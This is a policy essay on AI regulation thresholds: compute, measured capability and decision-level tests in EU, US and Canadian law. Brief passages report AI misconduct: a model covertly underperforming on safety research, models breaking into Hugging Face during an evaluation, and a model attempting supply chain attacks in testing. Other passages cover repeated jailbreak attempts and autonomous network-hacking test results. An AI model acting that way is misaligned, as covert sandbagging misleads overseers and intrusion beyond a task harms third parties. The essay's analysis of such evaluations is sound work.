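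Roodman and Bye measure the cost of answering a question with a finished model, so the 13-fold yearly fall they find does not show that the training compute for a given ability falls as fast. The cost of an answer depends most on the size of the model, but also on the price of chips and on how many words the model produces before it answers. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about the same as one with 70 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, but it needs about a ninth of the computation for each word it writes. If the two perform equally well, the price of an answer falls ninefold while training compute stays the same.

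Training has also become more efficient, though the rate is harder to estimate. The table shows how much compute an ability that required 10^25 FLOP would need two years later under three assumed rates of improvement.

| Assumed yearly fall in training compute for the same ability | Compute required after two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

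At the middle rate, a developer can match the abilities of an earlier model at the EU's threshold with about a ninth of the compute. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore more capable than earlier models at that level, but much further behind the leading models than they were. The threshold starts to cover models no longer considered advanced, while missing new models with the same abilities as those that first crossed it.

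Those abilities also reach ordinary hardware. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind frontier models.

Whether legislators should then raise or lower the threshold depends on whether the old abilities were dangerous, which compute can't show. If a model as capable as the leading models of 2024 could help someone cause a catastrophe, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. It should rise if two years of use have shown such models to be fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both arguments, and note that raising the threshold would also spare the growing number of smaller companies that can afford such training runs. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to move the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

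The number of models above each threshold will keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI computation and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They then divided that amount between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
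|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of regulated models could differ from the forecast, which includes models that their developers may never offer in Europe or the United States and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. If the forecast is roughly right, the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have more than four models per person by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the workload only temporarily, since more than twice as many models would exceed it by then as exceeded 10^25 in early 2025.

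Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If the law covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But if a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it remains just as dangerous after larger training runs have raised the threshold above it.

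### From capability to possible harm

Many useful abilities are also dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix the flaw or help a criminal exploit it. Heim and Koessler consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine, where long experience has established a direct relationship between the number and the danger. Training data also matters, and a specialised model may have modest general ability but a dangerous speciality.

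ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, is the clearest test case. Given part of a protein's chemical sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, an ESM3 model predicts the rest, so scientists can use it to propose proteins that do not exist in nature. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer offers the larger two through a service that filters requests.

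In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also concluded that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate the model at present. ESM3's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. This exceeds the Commission's guideline of 10^23 for general-purpose models, but ESM3 fails the guideline's other condition because it generates proteins, not language.

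Qureshi and colleagues assign the 10^24 figure to the smallest version, which cannot be right. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they mention, the standard approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the 98-billion-parameter version it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer to 10^24. The correction makes the problem for compute thresholds worse, because the smallest version, which anyone can download without the developer's filters, probably took less compute than even the lower guideline. It would also have fallen below the 10^23 threshold for biological models in the American executive order.

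The Commission could still designate ESM3 on its own initiative, and its criteria list biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the model must first count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret the term to include a model that does many different tasks within one field. In support, they cite a recital in the Act that associates generality with having at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines weigh against this reading because they exclude models trained specifically to simulate physical systems, but the Commission could revise them without new legislation.

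The legal argument is stronger than the evidence about danger. Peppin and colleagues, whom the ESM3 paper cites, consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Part of this disagreement is about whether to measure the relative or the absolute increase in risk. Suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps and has a 50 per cent chance at each, which makes the overall chance of success about 0.8 per cent. If a model raises the chance at four of the steps to 70 per cent, the overall chance rises almost fourfold, to 3 per cent. If one of the other steps, such as getting access to a suitable laboratory, succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the model still raises the overall chance almost fourfold, but only to about 0.006 per cent.

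Qureshi and colleagues rated each step by judgement from ESM3's documentation and did not measure these probabilities. Their work therefore supports requiring the developer to assess the risk more than it supports any estimate of how large the risk is.

### From possible harm to actual harm

Whether a dangerous ability injures anyone depends on the developer's safeguards, the victim's defences and the choices of whoever uses the model. Safeguards can change the risk considerably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who looked only at abilities would see that the newer model is better at hacking, but not that it is also harder to misuse.

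However, even a model that refuses most harmful requests may comply if a user keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI tries to prevent this by tracking suspicious activity across conversations and applying stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Safeguards of this kind don't work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months in October 2026. If that gap holds, the safeguards on a leading closed model give defenders about half a year to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has cautioned that earlier measurements of the gap may not predict how soon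 open models will match the latest advances.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. This suggests that a large jump in measured ability need not produce a visible jump in harm straight away. A flat count over a short period doesn't show that the models are safe, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and victims may not notice or report a break-in.

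When harm comes from many ordinary decisions, greater capability can raise or lower the total. Suppose an older model decides 1 million applications a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 20,000 errors. Its successor makes half as many mistakes per decision, so institutions trust it with 5 million applications, and the total rises to 50,000. Heim and Koessler make a similar point when they argue that people rely more heavily on capable models and so have more to lose when one fails. But if the number of applications had stayed the same, the better model would have halved the harm.

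Serious harm does not require much compute either. A benefits office might use a simple statistical model with a dozen inputs to flag suspected fraud. Training it on 100,000 old cases, with 100 passes through the data, would take about 7 × 10^8 operations by the standard approximation. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is more than 10^16 times higher. If staff stop payments whenever the model flags a case, a badly fitted model can leave thousands of families without money for food. A compute threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover almost all software.

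### Thresholds based on measured capability

A legislator can avoid the uncertain step from compute to capability by having models tested directly. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if suitable tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a score, and the standard moves whenever a company releases a more advanced model. This makes it harder for a provider to work out whether its model meets the capability standard than to calculate whether it has passed the compute threshold.

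Some developers set their own thresholds and describe the dangerous ability in words. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Both criteria measure how little human help a model needs, but they don't determine whether a person must approve what it does.

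Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out the "Critical" level, then increased its testing of safeguards and security. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the released model was the company's first to reach that level. So reaching "Critical" did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. The company chose the threshold, measured the model against it and decided which protections were sufficient.

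The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. In earlier tests, the designers planted a series of weaknesses for the model to find. This time they tried to build a secure network and left no deliberate way in. According to the institute's accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its specialists had modelled the likely threats and reviewed the design.

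GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

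Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The result is therefore evidence of possible harm, and anyone who used the public version against a company with a working security team would face obstacles that the test left out.

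Even with these reservations, the change since the spring is large. In April, the AI Security Institute reported the first success on a smaller, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of the 32 steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

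A compute threshold could hardly have distinguished the models that succeeded from the one that failed. All three are recent models from the same leading company and almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP, so all would fall under the EU's presumption. The test clearly separated them by an ability that bears directly on one kind of large-scale harm.

The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both successful models. The result fits the second part of the definition best, since the models planned and completed a whole attack on a hardened target. The evidence on the first part is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither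 model solved any "Elite" challenge. A law that adopted OpenAI's definition would need to specify how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

### When a test understates ability

A success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little opportunity, for example by limiting its computation. In its reports on a test called The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute plots the number of completed steps against the tokens each model used, up to 100 million for some models. A tester who stops at 10 million may record a lower ability than one who continues. A legal threshold based on the test would have to specify a token budget, and as prices fall, attackers will be able to afford more tokens than that.

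Testers can also give a model poor tools, or leave its safeguards on and mistake refusals for inability. A model may also covertly hold back. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A regulator can reduce these problems by requiring several independent teams to test a model with its safeguards off, a generous budget and good software around it. That is expensive, and few organisations have the expertise.

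Timing is harder to fix, because nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained. By then the developer has spent the money and has a strong reason to release the model. The model may also do harm before testing is finished, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

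## How a decision-level threshold works

Most decision-level thresholds depend on three things: whether the decision falls in an area the law lists, such as lending, hiring or health care; whether its effect on the person is serious enough; and how much the software contributed to it.

Small differences in wording can change the answers, as one case shows. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a personal loan of €15,000, or a similar amount in dollars from an American bank. The bank's software scores her application and recommends refusal. A loan officer opens the file, considers the recommendation and confirms it. In a variant, the software sends the refusal itself and no employee sees the file.

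### A general rule and a list in Europe

European law restricted automated decisions long before language models existed. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) traces this restriction to the Data Protection Directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced and expanded. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

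Article 22 has no list of areas, so the first question doesn't arise. The second is easy to answer here, because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The remaining question is whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The applicant is refused the €15,000 either way, but Article 22 applies if the software sends the refusal itself and generally doesn't if the officer weighs the file and could have granted the loan. The exception is when the bank draws strongly on the score. Under a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the score itself then counts as the decision, so Article 22 applies even though an officer was involved.

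A bank may fully automate a decision to refuse an applicant if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

The GDPR's wording came up for negotiation again in 2026. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft that restated the right, again subject to specific conditions, in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles).

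The EU's AI Act instead starts from a list. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists particular uses. For lending, it lists systems intended to assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud.

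The legislators decided which uses have serious effects when they wrote the list, so nobody has to prove that this refusal seriously harmed the applicant. The officer's role also matters much less than under the GDPR, because the classification depends on what the system is for. A credit-scoring system is high-risk even if an officer makes every decision. (Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses, but not systems that profile people, as credit scoring does.) If the same woman applied on behalf of her limited company, this entry would not cover the scoring of the company, because the entry applies only to natural persons.

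For now, though, the classification has little practical effect on the bank. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amending package had postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. Until the duties begin, a European applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on ordinary consumer and discrimination law.

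### Colorado's two Acts

Colorado passed the first broad American statute of this kind in 2024. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A decision was consequential only if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to jobs or to services such as lending, housing and medical care.

The legislature repealed the Act before it was due to take effect in June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

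The 2024 Act covered decisions about financial services, including lending, but exempted many of the banks and credit unions that make them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls this a contradiction. SB 26-189 removes the exemption for banks. It also drops the separate test of effect for refusals, so a decision need only relate to a consumer's access to a financial or lending service.

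A loan on worse terms has to meet a stricter test. It counts only if the terms are likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the borrower's access. An extra tenth of a percentage point of interest would probably not qualify, while a rate she could not pay would.

The new law replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence" as the test of how much the software must contribute to a decision. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law therefore still covers the refusal even though the loan officer confirmed it.

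Goodwin thinks this is probably a lower bar than the old one, but quotes only the first part of the definition. Under the second part, if the applicant had no income and the officer would have refused her whatever the software recommended, the bank could argue that the output did not affect the outcome.

Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, disagrees with Goodwin and describes the new law's scope as significantly narrower in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). For lending, Goodwin's reading is more accurate, because the law now covers banks that the old one exempted. Davis Wright Tremaine is right that the burden has shrunk, since the legislature removed the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty of care. It also excluded more routine uses, such as tools that only summarise information for a human reader.

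SB 26-189 excludes technology used for fraud prevention, including identity checks, and Annex III similarly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit. If a fraud filter blocks the applicant before the bank scores her application, she gets no loan, and neither of these credit rules protects her. The GDPR has no such blanket exclusion.

When Polis signed the law, it was uncertain whether Colorado could enforce it on schedule. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 Act, and a federal court had barred the attorney general from acting on violations of that Act or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

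### California and federal agencies

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A decision is significant if it determines whether someone gets financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care.

The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The officer in the example probably meets this test, which would put the refusal outside the rules. An officer who clicked "confirm" without looking at anything else would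 not meet it.

Even the fully automated refusal may fall outside California's rules, although lending is on the state's list of covered decisions. The rules rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That exemption applies to most of what a bank collects from someone who wants a personal loan.

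The federal government has a decision-level threshold for its own agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set it out in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This specifically includes decisions about access to credit, education, housing, insurance, employment and government services. The memorandum protects companies as well as individuals.

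The memorandum does not apply when a private bank refuses a loan. But the Department of Agriculture lends directly to farmers, and if it refused a farmer a loan mainly because of a software score, it would be using high-impact AI. The department would have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide for human oversight and appeals. Its chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements in writing.

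The table applies each threshold to the version of the case in which the officer considers the file and confirms the refusal.

| Law | Is the loan in a listed area? | Required effect | Required share of the software | Is this refusal covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No list | Legal or similarly significant | The whole decision | Generally no |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Yes, for individuals | Assumed from the list | Any, if the system is meant to assess creditworthiness | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |
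| Colorado, 2024 Act | Yes, but many banks were exempt | Material legal or similarly significant | A substantial factor | Often no, and the Act never took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | A refusal is enough | More than minimal, and affects the outcome | Yes, from January 2027 |
| California rules | Yes, but most bank data are exempt | Getting or not getting the service | Replaces or substantially replaces the human | No |
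| M-25-21 | Yes, if a federal agency decides | Legal, material, binding or significant | A principal basis | No |

These laws differ most in how large a role software must play in a decision before they apply. Colorado's older privacy statute draws finer distinctions about that role. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, consumers can opt out of profiling for decisions on lending and other essential services if the process is solely automated or a human merely reviews it. When a human is properly involved, the business may refuse the opt-out if it gives the consumer certain information.

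### Notice, explanation, review and prior human decision

A law that covers a bank's loan decisions also has to set the bank's duties. It can require the bank to tell applicants that software is involved, to explain a refusal, to have a person review a refusal on request, or to have a person decide before the applicant is affected. Legislators sometimes call all of these "human oversight" or "transparency", but they cost very different amounts and protect the applicant at different times.

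Review on request takes little staff time, mainly because few people ask for it. Suppose a lender receives 200,000 applications a year and refuses 50,000. If 4 per cent of the refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 1,000 hours of staff time a year, less than one full-time job. If a person had to spend half an hour deciding every application, the lender would need 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs.

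Giving notice takes even less work. Under SB 26-189, the bank must tell people before it uses the software on them, but it can do so with a prominent public notice or a link near the application form. The GDPR requires an organisation that makes solely automated decisions to disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

After refusing an applicant, a Colorado lender will have 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to tell the applicant how to find out which product the lender used and what kinds of data went into it. American lenders already send refusal notices under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements, the lender need not send another. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a comparable right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects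 them.

SB 26-189 also lets the applicant correct inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong salary figure, and ask for human review. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The bank has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

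In California, people can opt out of an automated decision before it is made, which amounts to asking for a human to decide. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Human review then comes only after the automated decision, which matters considerably to someone who needs money that week.

For most systems, Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, regulates design and does not require a person to make the decision. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A bank could meet these requirements with a small team that watches the system as a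 whole, while the software refuses individual applicants.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by their faces. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although legislators can waive this for some police and border uses. This duty depends entirely on the kind of system, so it applies whether a match leads to a question or an arrest.

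### Canada's impact levels

Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada's federal government grades each use of an automated decision system by its likely consequences, and the grade determines whether a person must make the final decision. The directive took effect in 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees management of the civil service, has revised it several times.

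The Directive applies only to federal departments, so it would not cover the bank's loan. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that helps an officer with a decision that could affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a client, which can be a person or a business. A score counts as help, and so does a summary of the client's file, although SB 26-189 generally excludes such summaries. The Directive does not cover a program that only rejects applicants below a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, because the program replaces no one's judgement.

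A real system is fairly close to the loan example. Borrowers who struggle to repay a Canada Student Loan can apply for relief. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes how the relief programme selects some applications to compare with tax records. A mismatch alone does not lead to refusal, but the borrower must send documents to explain it. Each award of relief lasts six months, and borrowers can ask for a decision to be reconsidered. A mistake could still leave someone with several months of payments they cannot afford.

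### How the questionnaire becomes a level

A department completes a questionnaire about its system at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk (mitigation).

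Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on small federal loans. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are the real ones.

| Risk area | What it covers | Maximum | Loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, public scrutiny | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who built it, who is accountable, whether there is a fallback | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it changes with use | 15 | 9 |
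| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Severity, reversibility, duration, effects on different groups | 52 | 32 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 169 | 95 |

The department divides the total by the maximum, which here gives 95 / 169, or 56 per cent. A result up to 25 per cent means Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent Level III (high), and anything above that Level IV (very high). The loan system is therefore Level III.

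A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The maximum is 77 points, so a department needs at least 62 and gets no deduction with fewer. With the deduction, the loan system's score falls from 95 to 80.75, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II.

That one point would determine whether an official has to make the final decision on each loan. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and people must also intervene at specific stages of the process.

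The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a revision that kept the same dividing line. It added that at the lower levels, people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, and that at the upper levels, they should check the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

Other requirements are stricter at higher levels. In the 2023 version, a Level I system needs no outside review, while a Level IV system needs at least two expert reviewers. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a Level IV one.

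There is a reasonable case for the deduction. A department that has checked its data, kept an audit trail and set up a good appeals process has made serious mistakes less likely, and the deduction encourages other departments to do the same. But some mitigation points come from consultations, and consulting more colleagues doesn't make a wrong refusal easier to undo. Letting mitigation reduce the paperwork without changing the rule on human decisions would be more consistent.

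### Reversibility and duration

The Directive's descriptions of the four levels emphasize how reversible a decision's effects are and how long they last. At Level I, the effects are usually reversible and brief. At Level II they are likely to be reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV irreversible and perpetual.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Officials choose one of four answers on reversibility, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and one of four on duration: brief, months, years or perpetual. They also rate the severity of the effects on rights, dignity and privacy, health, and economic interests. For the refused loan, they might answer that the effects are likely to be reversible and could last months. If the borrower loses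 her business in the meantime, "difficult to reverse" and "years" would be more accurate.

These answers add less to the score than the descriptions suggest. The impact area is worth 52 points, three fewer than the data area. If an irreversible decision got the maximum points for both the kind of decision and its impact, but none elsewhere, it would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent. That is Level II, which would allow the system to make the decision without a human. In practice, such a system would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III, and those would have to come from matters such as data sources and system design.

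An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* stated that the levels differed in the reversibility and expected duration of impacts. The 2026 edition adds the system's operating context and the risk from its data. This description matches the scoring better, but it links the requirement for a human decision less directly to lasting harm.

The tool also requires officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rewards departments for not finding out, because one that has never studied whether its mistakes can be undone gets the same points as one that has shown they can.

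In a published assessment, IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, scored its system for sorting work permit applications at 52 for risk and 35 for mitigation, which put it in Level II. If the maximums from the tool's earlier edition applied (126 for risk and 46 for mitigation), the scores were 41 and 76 per cent, and the mitigation score was two points too low for the deduction. The system would have been in Level II even with the deduction.

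Raw scores are not comparable across editions of the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps recalculate employment insurance claims show 30 points and Level I. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system for reducing a backlog of such claims show only 27 points but Level II, presumably because that assessment used an edition with a lower maximum.

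Departments do their own scoring, but they must publish the final results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible answer. The Directive is an internal government rule, and the consequences for breaking it are administrative measures under the Financial Administration Act. It does not give a refused applicant anything like the GDPR's right to contest the decision, although departments must tell clients about any existing appeals.

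### Decisions reserved by kind

None of these rules was written for decisions about the use of force. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. M-25-21 and Canada's Directive both exclude national security systems, and the Directive also does not apply to the Canadian Armed Forces.

For nuclear weapons, governments have taken a simpler approach and reserved the decision to use them for humans. President Biden and President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. This approach does not require anyone to score the consequences or measure how much the software contributes to the decision, and adding safeguards does not loosen it. This makes sense where one irreversible mistake could kill millions of people.

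Both governments put the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. They did not sign a treaty, define "control" or agree on a way to verify compliance. The commitment also sets no limit on how much software may do before the decision. If a program detects what it classifies as a missile launch, estimates the target and ranks the possible responses, a president with a few minutes to choose is still formally in control.

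The American government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was more specific. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That promise covers warning and analysis as well as the order, but it was a statement of American policy and did not bind China.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in "The AI arms race has a new front", China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always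 under human control". That principle applies to AI in general.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 commitment and requires less of the people who make them. Armies use software to plan fuel deliveries as well as to select targets, and "military decisions" could include both. A person can also be "involved" without being in control, for example by glancing at a program's list of 50 targets and approving them all at once. Without a written text, neither government can point to wording that rules this out.

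## How well decision categories track consequence

A decision-level threshold is based on the effect on a person, so a regulator using one need not infer harm from compute. Suppose a landlord's software adds up points for each applicant and rejects anyone who scores below 60. The formula could run on a pocket calculator, but the rejected applicant is denied a home, and California's rules list housing among the significant decisions. No such rule applies to a language model that cost $100 million to train and drafts birthday messages, because the worst likely outcome is a badly written message.

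The same tool can also move in and out of a category as its use changes. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, gives the example of document analysis, which may be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in a personnel department and low-risk in a marketing department. Software that plans shifts around expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it plans them around employees' characteristics.

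The AI Act does not cover software that only follows fixed rules, so very simple formulas can fall outside it. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines also exclude some systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but do not define the term. If the landlord wrote the points table by hand, the Act would probably not apply, although the same people would lose the same homes. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this problem because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

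### Severity for one person and the number of people

Most decision-level thresholds depend on how badly a decision affects one person. The Commission considers the number of people affected when deciding whether to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, but a bank that scores ten borrowers a year is in the same class as one that scores a million.

Decision-level laws generally cover a small mortgage lender's decisions but not a shopping app's decisions about which customers get a $2 discount.

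| | Mortgages (covered) | Discounts (not covered) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 200 | 20 million |
| Wrong decisions, at 5 per cent | 10 | 1 million |
| Loss per wrong decision | $50,000 | $2 |
| Total loss | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Staff time if a person spends half an hour on each decision | 100 hours | 10 million hours |

The uncovered discount decisions do four times as much damage in dollars as the covered mortgage decisions, so a legislator who looked only at the totals would regulate discounts before mortgages. Few people would accept that order, because ten borrowers have each lost $50,000, while most of the shoppers will never notice the missing $2.

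Economists often allow for this by assuming that every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. The harm from losing an amount L out of total wealth W is then

harm = log₂(W / (W − L))

If everyone starts with $60,000, the ten borrowers together suffer the equivalent of about 26 halvings and the million shoppers about 48. The missed discounts still do more harm, but less than twice as much. At a starting wealth of $51,000 the two totals are about equal, and below that the borrowers' losses do more harm. Some people would say that no number of missed discounts could outweigh one ruined family.

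The small losses are still a practical concern. Someone who has lost $50,000 has good reason to appeal or hire a lawyer, but hardly anyone will sue over $2, so the app's owner can leave the fault in place for years unless a regulator looks for it.

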